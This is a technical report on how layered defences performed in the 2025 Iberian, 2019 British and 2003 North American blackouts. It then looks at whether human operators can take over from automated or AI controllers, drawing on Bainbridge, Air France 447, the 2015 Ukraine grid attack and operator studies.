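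Besides the active power that customers pay for, an alternating-current grid carries reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment. Engineers measure it in megavars (MVAr). The local balance of reactive power largely determines the voltage, and a surplus can cause overvoltage. Long, lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and raise the voltage. Motors and heavily loaded lines absorb it and lower the voltage, as do shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect for this purpose. A power station can produce or absorb reactive power, depending on its settings.

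In the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the European grid in two episodes, each lasting a few minutes. Operators in Spain and France followed their agreed procedure and damped the swings. They reduced Spain's exports and, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), connected 11 more transmission lines in Spain. Both measures left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors during the swings, when the voltage was temporarily low. At 12:32 the voltage was still within its permitted range, but the grid had less protection against a further rise.

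| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants in Spain reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation starts to disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia starts to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
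| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to neighbouring countries disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The separation from France came 24 seconds after the Granada trip. The plant near Granada had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, and the grid lost both when it tripped. The voltage rose further, protection systems disconnected other plants, and each disconnection removed more absorption.

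Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, express this chain reaction as a ratio. For a relay that acts without delay, a first trip causes a second if K reaches 1, where

K = S × Q / (n × h)

Here Q is the reactive power absorption lost in the first trip, and S is how much each megavar of lost absorption raises the grid voltage at the second plant. The relay may measure the voltage behind a transformer with ratio n, and h is the gap between the relay's reading and its trip threshold.

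Suppose S is 0.02 kV per MVAr and n is 1. Losing 165 MVAr then raises the voltage by 3.3 kV. A plant with a margin of 5 kV stays connected, because K is 0.66, but a plant with a margin of 3 kV trips. If the plant that tripped was absorbing 150 MVAr, the voltage rises by another 3 kV. The total rise of 6.3 kV then trips the plant with the 5 kV margin too.

The transformer matters because many relays do not measure the voltage that the control room monitors. Just before the Granada trip, the 400 kV grid there was at 417.9 kV, below even the 420 kV limit that Portugal uses. A transformer can adjust its ratio to bring a high voltage down to an acceptable one, but it usually waits 30 to 120 seconds before each adjustment. If its ratio gives 220 kV when the grid is at 400 kV, it gives about 230 kV at 417.9 kV until it adjusts. A relay on the lower-voltage side may trip while the control room's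 screens show nothing wrong. Albustami and Taha point out that the usual N-1 software does not check these relays' thresholds, so a grid can pass the N-1 test and still be one trip away from a cascade.

### Load shedding against the wrong hazard

Automatic load-shedding relays in Spain and Portugal disconnected hydroelectric pumps and then blocks of customers as the frequency fell. The panel found that the schemes performed as the rules required but could not stop the collapse.

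The load-shedding schemes addressed the wrong problem. ENTSO-E's 2022 description of defence plans presents them as a way to stop a fall in frequency once ordinary reserves are no longer enough. Disconnecting demand is the right response when a grid has lost generation and the remaining plants can stay connected. In Iberia, plants were disconnecting because the voltage was too high. Shedding demand did not lower the voltage, so it could not stop the next plant from tripping.

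It may also have made the voltage problem worse. Customers' motors absorb reactive power, and the current they draw loads the lines, so disconnecting them tends to raise the voltage. If relays disconnect 500 MW of demand and the rise in voltage trips one more plant like the one near Granada, the balance between supply and demand improves by only 145 MW, and the grid loses another 165 MVAr of absorption.

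The published analyses mostly agree that load shedding tended to raise the voltage. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, states that it "even further increased voltage". The Spanish government's committee concluded more cautiously, according to Enlit's summary, that load shedding may have contributed to the rise. The expert panel's diagram of causes includes the loss of absorption by customers' equipment as well as by generators. Albustami and Taha list the disconnection of customers and pumps among the causes of the voltage rise in the final minute.

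The size of the effect is unknown. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that load shedding worked correctly on its own network but that it lacks the information to assess what happened on the local distribution networks. Load shedding did not start the collapse. Citing the panel, Albustami and Taha note that overvoltages were widespread before relays disconnected any customers. By then, over 2,000 MW of generation had tripped. Load shedding came late, failed to stop the collapse, and probably did some harm.

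*Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) puts Iberia's inertia at a low 2.19 to 2.69 seconds, but the panel's simulations showed that Iberia would have lost synchronism even with more inertia. A larger reserve of reactive power, however, could have prevented the cascade.

One automatic layer succeeded when Iberia fell out of step with the rest of Europe and relays disconnected the lines to France. A small area of south-western France had a brief disturbance, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports no significant effect elsewhere. The continental grid as a whole degraded gracefully, since it lost two countries and kept the rest. Within Iberia, relays disconnected customers in planned blocks, but supply never settled at a lower level, and everyone lost power within seconds.

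### Fixed settings and manual switches

Spain had a layer of defence for each stage of the emergency.

| Layer | What it was meant to deal with | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage control by conventional power stations | Everyday changes in voltage | Several stations often missed their targets |
| Shunt reactors | Everyday changes in voltage | Staff had no time to connect the remaining ones |
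| Overvoltage relays at power plants | Damage to the plant | They protected the plants but made the grid's voltage rise |
| Load shedding | Falling frequency | It worked as designed but did not address the voltage |
| Separation from France | Loss of synchronism | It protected the rest of Europe |
| Restart plans | A total blackout | Several local restarts failed, but the grid recovered overnight |

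The overvoltage relays were separate devices, but they all responded to the same rise in voltage, and many had thresholds close together. A simple check for independence would have missed this common-cause failure because the relays shared no sensor, network or software. Spain also allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while some generators only had to stay connected up to that voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel found some relays set to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and others that tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

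The renewable plants' controls show that a simple rule can make a disturbance worse. Most of the plants ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in a constant ratio to active power. This rule is simple because it needs no voltage measurement or communication, but a plant that follows it does not respond to voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, the ratio is about 0.2, so when the large plants cut their output by 500 MW, they also absorbed about 100 MVAr less reactive power, which raised the voltage further when it was already rising.

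A rule that responds to voltage can be almost as simple. The plant measures the voltage at its own terminals and absorbs more reactive power as that voltage rises, much as a governor responds to the speed of its own shaft. This requires no outside signal, and inverters can do it within a few tenths of a second. An emergency control should therefore depend on as few things as possible, but it has to respond to the quantity that is in danger.

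The shunt reactors had a different weakness in that they depended on people. ENTSO-E reports that about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. The other 42 percent was available in principle, but staff had to decide which reactors to connect and then switch them in by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only automatic voltage control from generators, direct-current links or STATCOMs could have helped in that time. STATCOMs are electronic devices that can absorb or supply reactive power within about a tenth of a second. A relay that connected a reactor above a fixed voltage would have relied on only one local measurement instead of human judgement.

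Conventional power stations had a duty to control voltage, but the rules did not clearly specify how fast they had to respond. The grid operator checked their performance afterwards, and a station passed for the hour if it met its target in at least nine of twelve samples. On the morning of the blackout, several stations met their targets less than 75 percent of the time. The panel did not decide whether these stations had broken the rules. Under layer-of-protection analysis, a safeguard that no one tests at the speed an emergency requires would get no credit as protection against a fast rise in voltage.

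Spain had near misses before the blackout. The American research institute EPRI describes repeated breaches of voltage limits and frequent disconnections by overvoltage relays, and treats them as symptoms of a systemic problem. The official classification of incidents could also miss a fast one. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reports that Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent above its nominal value for 16 seconds, but a voltage violation has to last more than 30 seconds to count, so the grid collapsed before it had formally violated the criterion.

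### The panel's recommendations on defence plans

The panel wants grid operators to update their defence plans to detect and respond to rapid voltage changes. It described the existing framework as "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse". Its recommendations, which are voluntary, also include automatic control of shunt reactors, voltage control instead of fixed power factor wherever possible, and checks on every plant's protection settings.

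A new defence plan needs more than a voltage condition added to the existing load-shedding rule, because disconnecting customers helps correct low frequency but makes high voltage harder to control. If a relay did not disconnect customers while the voltage was high, the frequency might collapse. It makes more sense to connect reactors and have generators absorb more reactive power first, which lowers the voltage without worsening the supply shortage. Load can then still be shed if the frequency keeps falling.

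To deal with backfeeding from rooftop solar, the panel suggests that load-shedding relays skip any district that is sending power into the grid. It also recommends regular joint exercises and real-time information on what each relay would disconnect. The real-time information would have been useful in April 2025, when no one could say exactly how much demand the relays controlled at that moment.

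The last layer, restarting the grid, worked slowly. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored soon after midnight, and Spain's at about four o'clock the next morning. Engineers could not restart Galicia, Andalusia and some other regions from local power stations, so these regions had to wait for supply from neighbouring areas. Phone systems at local network companies and power stations also failed, although the transmission operators' own systems kept working. The panel therefore recommends restart tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup communications that do not use public networks. A fallback for AI needs the same test, because staff who have to run the grid by phone need phones that work without grid power.

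The hazard probably exists outside Spain too. The panel found similar causes in a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that an ENTSO-E investigation had found that overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Great Britain's load shedding was used for the hazard it was designed for, a sudden loss of generation. Late on a Friday afternoon, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. According to TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*, a consultancy's summary of the grid operator's findings, about 500 MW of small generators then disconnected, the Hornsea offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 MW, and the gas-fired power station at Little Barford lost 641 MW. In total, the grid lost nearly 1,900 MW in little more than a minute.

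The first layer was about 1,000 MW of frequency response, mostly from generators and batteries. Utility Week's *Frequency response performance 'inadequate'* (2020) reported that the energy regulator Ofgem found a 14 percent shortfall among providers that had to respond within ten seconds. Full delivery would probably not have prevented the power cut, because Hornsea and Little Barford alone lost almost 1,400 MW, more than this layer could cover.

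The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz and load shedding began within 80 seconds of the lightning strike, according to Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?*. Relays disconnected 931 MW of demand, which AFRY's *GB load loss on 9 August 2019* estimates at roughly 5 percent of the total. That stopped the fall, and the control room brought on more generation to restore the frequency. The grid degraded gracefully, in that about 1.1 million customers lost power but the rest of the country kept it.

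The rescue worked even though the grid operator had underestimated a common cause of generator disconnections. Small generators have protection that disconnects them when they seem to be feeding an isolated piece of network, which could endanger repair crews. A sudden shift in the voltage waveform or a rapid change in frequency triggers this protection, but lightning on a distant line can cause the same changes. Some generators therefore disconnected immediately after the strike and more did so as the frequency fell, which made the national emergency worse even though their protection was working as designed.

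Ofgem found that another line may have had a fault at about the same time. According to Utility Week, that fault could have caused the loss of up to 1,600 MW once small generators had disconnected, again more than the reserve. The operator had been planning for the loss of one large source, but one fault could disconnect that source and hundreds of small ones, so an N-1 calculation that leaves out these linked losses overstates the reserve margin.

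The worst disruption was on the railways, even though the grid recovered quickly. UKERC's *What happened on August 9th* describes two types of train in south-east England whose power converters tripped when the frequency reached 49.0 Hz. On some of them the equipment locked itself out, and the train could not move until a technician came with a laptop. The stranded trains blocked important routes for hours. The converters tripped at a higher frequency than the 48.8 Hz at which the grid began to disconnect customers, so these trains stopped before load shedding could protect them.

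A fallback can fail in the same way. If a controller shuts down safely but only a specialist can restart it, a disturbance of a few minutes can interrupt service for hours. Designers should test how a system returns to normal as well as how it stops, and compare its trip settings with those of the surrounding grid.

Although the relays preserved the grid, the choice of customers to disconnect was also crude. It did not distinguish well between essential services and other customers, and the essential services affected included a few hospitals, an airport and a water treatment works. The UK government afterwards called for a fundamental review of the load-shedding scheme and a definition of an essential service.

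### North America, 14 August 2003

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 developed much more slowly. It began in Ohio and eventually cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Operators had more than an hour to intervene, but those at the centre of the trouble did not know they had an emergency.

The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout found that alarm software had failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. At 14:14, the program that warned operators of equipment problems stopped working without any sign that it had stopped, so the lack of alarms seemed to mean that nothing was wrong. When the server running the program later failed, the stalled program moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The backup didn't protect against this fault because it ran the same software on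 the same queue of alarms.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines sagged into overgrown trees and tripped, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Each loss put more current on the remaining lines. Neighbouring companies phoned to report problems, but FirstEnergy's operators, without alarms of their own, were slow to believe them. Technical staff knew about the server failures but did not make sure the operators knew.

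The region had another layer of defence, a coordinating organisation that monitored several companies' networks. It normally ran software that estimated the condition of the grid from many measurements and tested that estimate against the N-1 rule. That software was also not working for much of the afternoon, partly because it lacked correct information about lines that were out of service. The two monitoring systems failed for different reasons, which left both organisations without a working view of the danger in Ohio.

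At 16:05:57 a fourth major line tripped because its relay registered the heavy current and low voltage as a short circuit. The cascade was automatic from then on and largely over by 16:13. The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that trip could have prevented the cascade. That is about 2.4 percent of the demand eventually lost.

Ohio's automatic load shedding responded to frequency, which was close to normal because the state was part of an enormous connected grid with plenty of generation. The danger was overloaded lines and low local voltage, and the area had no automatic load shedding for either. Disconnecting customers would have been the right action, but nothing triggered it in time. Load shedding in Iberia also responded to frequency, and it disconnected customers when the voltage was too high.

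Relays disconnected customers once the grid started to break apart, but most of the separated areas still collapsed instead of losing service in planned steps. Some areas with enough generation of their own kept running, including part of western New York, and engineers used them to help restart the rest. No one had planned for the grid to break at those places.

### What an AI controller might have changed

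An advisory AI could have helped most in Ohio, because operators had about an hour to act. If it had read the line measurements directly and run on separate computers, it might have reported the loss of the first line while there was still time to reduce the load on the others. An AI that read only the alarm list would have found nothing to report. A separate timer on the alarm program, like the one that can guard a switching monitor, could also have helped.

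Advice to operators might have helped in the half hour before the Iberian blackout, but would have been useless in the final 38 seconds. Software could have warned them that connecting more lines to stop the swings would reduce the voltage margin. Albustami and Taha built a tool of this kind using a physical model instead of machine learning. It checks how close each plant's relay is to tripping and looks for fast actions that would keep the plant connected. In simulations, it flagged every event that caused a further trip within the time the relays take to act. One of these simulations reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout on a 2,000-bus grid.

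That result is encouraging, but the tool requires the relays' settings and the voltages they measure, or at least reliable bounds on both. Without these, it reports that it cannot certify the plant as safe. A learned controller would lack the same information and might not report the problem. Europe had no earlier overvoltage blackout to supply training data, and a controller trained on simulated ones with the official settings would have learned that plants stay connected at voltages where some actually tripped.

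A closed-loop AI could have connected the remaining reactors within seconds if their switches accepted remote commands. A fixed voltage relay could have done the same, with far less to verify. The AI might have been able to act earlier, before the voltage reached the relay's threshold. But it might also have disconnected reactors during the earlier swings, as the operators did, because that was a reasonable response to low voltage at the time.

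AI could have made the start of the Iberian cascade more likely. Rapid changes in plants' output, some of which followed changes in market schedules, caused rapid changes in voltage. If many plants used similar AI systems to respond to the same prices, they might reduce output together and faster than they do now. Fixed limits on how fast a plant may change its output would protect the grid whether the change was caused by an AI, a trader or the weather.

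In the British blackout, an AI would have had little to decide in 80 seconds. It could have helped earlier by estimating how many small generators would disconnect after a fault, since Ofgem doubted that the operator's estimates were robust enough. The operator might then have bought more reserve. Whether that reserve would have been worth the extra cost depends on how often such faults occur, which cannot be judged from one incident.

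None of these counterfactuals gives a probability that an AI would have prevented the blackout. Investigators also study incidents that have already become serious, so disturbances that the first layer stopped are mostly missing from the record. Load shedding preserved the grid in Britain but not in Iberia. Even if those two cases were a random sample, one success in two attempts would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. None of the three incidents began with an intruder, as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity companies did.

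## Human takeover: evidence from incidents and experiments

Most plans for AI in infrastructure assume that an operator can step in as the last safeguard when the software fails. Official guidance and the EU AI Act also call for human oversight. Takeover works only if the operator notices the failure, understands it and acts in time, and if the equipment still responds. Most of the evidence on whether people can do this comes from aviation, chemical plants and electricity networks without AI.

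### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the automatic system and take over when it can't control the process. Because the operator no longer does the easy work, they lose the practice that helped them in hard cases.

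Manual skill is the most obvious loss. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output in a few smooth steps, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so someone who has watched an automated plant for years may be inexperienced again. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same could happen in control rooms where today's staff learned to run the grid without AI.

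Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at short notice must act without that knowledge. People also can't watch for rare faults all day, because after about half an hour even a motivated person can't keep watching effectively when little changes on the display. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

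A more reliable AI gives operators less practice at taking over. Suppose five crews share the shifts in a control room, and someone has to take over from the AI twice a year. Each crew then does so about once every two and a half years. If a better model requires a takeover only once every two years, each crew waits ten years on average. Bainbridge likewise concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training.

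Her paper is a short review of other people's experiments and industrial practice, and it gives no failure rates for takeovers. It also predates learned controllers. She pointed out that if a computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. This problem is worse with a learned controller, because the operator has no written rules to check against, even afterwards.

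Grid operators may not have lost much practice yet. In interviews and questionnaires for a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Svensson found that a more volatile power system has shifted control-room tasks from monitoring to action. If an AI took over those actions, operators would go back to monitoring.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, published the official account in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected.

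The captain was out of the cockpit, and the copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls. He raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said that they had lost the speeds and mentioned the change of control law. He then asked several times for a descent. At 46 seconds the stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose, but the copilot at the controls continued to raise it.

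The captain returned after about a minute and a half, when the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the water four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. In the original fault, the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Holding the nose and thrust roughly where they had been would probably have kept the aircraft flying until the readings returned.

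The aircraft's flight computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, according to one of several control laws.

| Control law | What the stick commands | Protection against a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | How sharply the flight path curves up or down, and how fast the aircraft rolls | The computers prevent a stall, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back |
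| Alternate 1 | The same as in normal law | A warning only |
| Alternate 2 | The same for up and down, but the stick moves the roll controls directly | A warning only |
| Direct | The position of the control surfaces | A warning only |

The computers change to alternate 2 if the airspeed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in a second, or if they have rejected one of the three speed readings and the other two disagree too much.

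This is a reasonable fallback for the machine. The computers stop using an unreliable measurement, in line with the argument that emergency control should depend on fewer things. But the pilots' task became harder. They had to fly by hand at high altitude, without stall protection or the speed readings that would normally help them avoid a stall. The roll controls also responded differently, and the copilot at first moved the stick almost from one stop to the other.

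The stall warning then became misleading. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the readings of the wing's angle to the air as invalid, and the warning stops. This happened while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again, which could have made lowering the nose seem like a mistake.

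A control room could face a similar problem. Suppose an AI runs 50 power plants and keeps every power line within its limit. If the line flow readings contradict each other, control switches to a fixed rule that uses only the total power shortfall. The rule doesn't account for line limits, so staff must prevent overloads themselves, using the same readings that caused the switch. Designers should therefore list the tasks each fallback leaves to staff and check that staff will have the information to do them.

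The crash supports Bainbridge's argument, but it isn't purely a case of lost skill. Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, one about four months before the accident and the other about six. However, the BEA's record of the left-seat copilot's stall training has a single entry, from the course for an A320 licence he obtained in 1998. The copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, with only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, so he probably had little recent practice flying by hand in cruise. The flight recorders show clearly what happened, but the reasons for the crew's actions are partly inferred. One crash also can't show how often crews cope with the same fault, and the BEA studied other cases in which A330s and similar A340s lost airspeed readings in cruise.

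### The attack on Ukraine's distribution companies

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three local electricity distributors in Ukraine. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) states that the attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. At one company, operators watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open the breakers.

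The attackers also tried to delay repairs. They overwrote the software in the devices that linked the control centres to the breakers, erased parts of computers' hard drives, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. They blocked one company's call centre with a flood of calls.

Staff disconnected the control systems and sent engineers to the substations. According to SANS, an American cybersecurity training organisation, they switched the equipment from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours. The control systems took much longer to repair, and over two months later the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely.

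People were therefore an effective safeguard in restoring supply, but not in preventing the outage. Several conditions made the restoration possible:

- The attackers damaged computers and communication devices but left the breakers intact, and the breakers could still work by hand.
- The companies had enough staff who knew how to operate the substations.
- The attack hit local distribution, so staff could reconnect customers to a grid that was still running and did not have to rebuild its balance of supply and demand.
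- The outage did not spread while the engineers travelled.

The number of substations affected also mattered. Suppose a crew needs 45 minutes for each substation, including travel. It can visit eight in six hours, so seven crews can cover 50 substations in that time. If an attack opened breakers at 500 substations, the same seven crews would need more than two days.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a small share of consumers. SANS also warns that companies that depend more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their networks by hand. A company that removed its manual switches, or the people who know how to use them, because an AI made them seem unnecessary would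 lose the safeguard that worked in Ukraine.

### Studies of operators working with AI

Recent experiments mostly test whether AI advice helps people who are already in control. *Managing the unexpected* and a related 2024 study both used a simulated formaldehyde plant with a control room modelled on a real one.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups of 23. The groups had different kinds of support, such as a reorganised alarm system or on-screen procedures, and one group also had an AI adviser. The study aimed to predict from participants' behaviour whether they would respond correctly to alarms. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compared a group without AI with a group whose screen had an AI suggestion box, which gave the cause of a predicted failure and a short procedure before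 the alarm sounded.

In both experiments the participants ran the plant and the AI only advised them, so the experiments can't show how long a person needs to take over from an AI that has been running the plant, or how many mistakes that person would make. Groups of 23 are also too small to estimate the rate of rare errors well. Even if nobody in a group made a serious mistake, the true rate could be as high as 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

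Warnings have been easier to study. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested people who supervised self-driving ground vehicles and drones during rare hazards. Signals they could feel, with or without a visual display, improved their awareness compared with a visual display alone, without increasing their workload. This fits Bainbridge's point that people can't rely on their eyes to catch rare events. But the study measured awareness and workload with rating scales, and someone who feels well informed may still choose the wrong action.

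Research in grid control rooms has concentrated on designing and evaluating advisory tools. AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic, envisages three arrangements: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full control by AI. The project has built much of what a takeover experiment needs, including programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the EU's summary of the project up to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and methods for measuring operators' workload and trust. However, it reports no measurements from operators, so it provides no evidence yet that they can take over successfully.

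GridOptions, a tool used by the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT, belongs to the first arrangement. It offers operators several plans, up to a day ahead, for relieving overloaded lines, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) notes that people keep full control. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026), Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos held two sessions in TenneT's control room where operators explained their reasoning aloud. As an expected problem came closer, the forecasts became more certain, but the operators had less time to decide.

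Koster and colleagues propose different forms of advice for different times. A day ahead, operators and AI would explore several forecasts together. During the day they would prepare a set of plans, and in real time they would quickly look for a single plan. In the real-time example, the operator limits the search to one region and gives the AI less than five minutes. Even this could be too slow for a frequency emergency, which allows far less than five minutes. The proposal comes from a design exercise without a control group, and two of the three researchers work for TenneT.

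Older experiments that Bainbridge cites had mixed results. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand, but an autopilot helped them in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, computer assistance worsened performance because operators still made all the decisions and also had to check the computer. The benefit of AI support probably depends on how busy the operator is, so it may differ between a quiet afternoon and a storm.

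A proper takeover test would let an AI run a simulated grid for hours and then make the AI fail without warning, sometimes with frozen readings. Researchers would record when experienced operators noticed the failure, how soon they acted correctly and what errors they made, then compare the results with those of operators who had run the same grid by hand. As in tests of a fallback controller, researchers would need about 30 successes in a row to show that operators fail no more than one takeover in ten. None of the recent studies above ran such a test, so a grid company has to measure takeover times in its own control room.

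### Which hazards allow time for a person

A takeover works only if

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ < T

where t₁ is the time to notice the problem, t₂ the time to understand it, t₃ the time to choose an action, t₄ the time for the action to take effect, and T the time before serious harm.

Suppose a line will overheat in ten minutes. An operator notices the alarm in 30 seconds, takes three minutes to understand the problem and one to choose a power plant, then spends two minutes phoning it. The plant takes two minutes to change its output. The whole response takes eight and a half minutes, just fast enough. If the operator first needed 15 minutes to become familiar with the state of the grid, the line would overheat.

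| Hazard | Time available | What has to be automatic | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented hydro plant cuts its output by 500 MW | About 14 seconds | Governors, fallback controller, load-shedding relays | Restore the reserve afterwards |
| Voltage rises from plant to plant, as in Iberia in 2025 | Less than a minute | Voltage control and reactor switching | Keep a larger margin beforehand, restart the grid afterwards |
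| A gauge freezes at 7 m while the water tank fills | 10 minutes | A separate high-level alarm, and a cut-off if nobody responds | Stop the pump first and find the cause later |
| Lines fail one by one, as in Ohio in 2003 | More than an hour | Alarms, and a check that the alarms work | Diagnose the problem and disconnect customers |
| Intruders open breakers, as in Ukraine in 2015 | Hours, if the outage does not spread | Protection of the equipment | Isolate the control system and close breakers by hand |

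Bainbridge argued that if a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. She concluded that nobody should build a process if the consequences of such a failure are unacceptable and engineers cannot build a reliable automatic response. By the same reasoning, a grid company should not let an AI control equipment directly if a bad command could cause a collapse in seconds and only an operator could stop it.

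In cases that are neither very fast nor slow, highly practised responses can give operators more time. The water-tank operator can stop the pump without knowing why the level is wrong. Equipment can also provide time. For example, a battery that supplies 200 MW for 30 minutes (100 MWh) could cover a 200 MW shortfall while staff work out what has happened. The automatic response only has to keep the grid stable until people can solve the rest of the problem.

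### Making takeover workable

Early warning is difficult because a good controller can hide a developing fault. Suppose debris slowly blocks the water intake of a hydro plant. The AI opens the gates wider to keep the output at 600 MW, so the operator sees no change in output until the gates can open no further. An alarm triggered by an unusual gate position for that output could warn the operator hours before an alarm on output, which would come too late.

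For this reason Bainbridge rejected graceful degradation as an aim for computers and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". This is compatible with the principle of losing service in planned steps, because customers should lose as little service as possible while the operator should learn at once that the controller has failed or changed mode. A control room can permanently display who or what is in control and play a sound at every change. It must also distinguish a safe reading from a missing one. The stall warning in the Air France cockpit stopped because the measurements had become invalid, and no alarms appeared in Ohio because the alarm program had failed.

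When operators have only ten minutes to act in an emergency, it is also better to give them one or two prepared actions, with a plain statement of what each would do, than several plans with arguments for and against each. The longer list is useful the day before, when there is time to compare the plans. The fallback should make routine adjustments itself so that the crew can look for the fault.

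Regular drills are the only direct remedy for fading skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impossible, giving them simulator practice. A grid crew could run the fixed-rule fallback for half an hour on a calm day while the AI only gives advice, which would also test the fallback. A yearly two-hour exercise like the one NERC requires for backup control centres is not enough, because if five crews share the work, it may train only the crew on duty that day.

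The drills should vary, because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The Air France 447 crash supports this, since both copilots had recently practised for the fault that occurred. A useful control-room exercise would begin with an unexplained loss of the AI and some wrong readings, and the crew would have to work out which readings to trust.

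Companies must staff shifts for emergencies rather than routine operation. If AI lets a company cut a shift from four operators to two, those two must be able to run the fallback, answer calls and diagnose the fault at the same time. Calling in an expert helps only in slower emergencies, because the expert needs time to understand the situation, as the captain of Air France Flight 447 did when he returned to a cockpit already in crisis.

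Finally, the equipment has to work without the AI and its network. SANS and E-ISAC recommend separate communications for essential services, enough spare devices, and rehearsals in which staff cut off remote access and isolate the control system. Companies that adopt AI should also keep manual switches at substations, printed network diagrams, and enough vehicles and crews for the sites they may have to reach. They can test this each year by disconnecting remote control at a few substations and measuring how long crews take to restore normal operation by hand.
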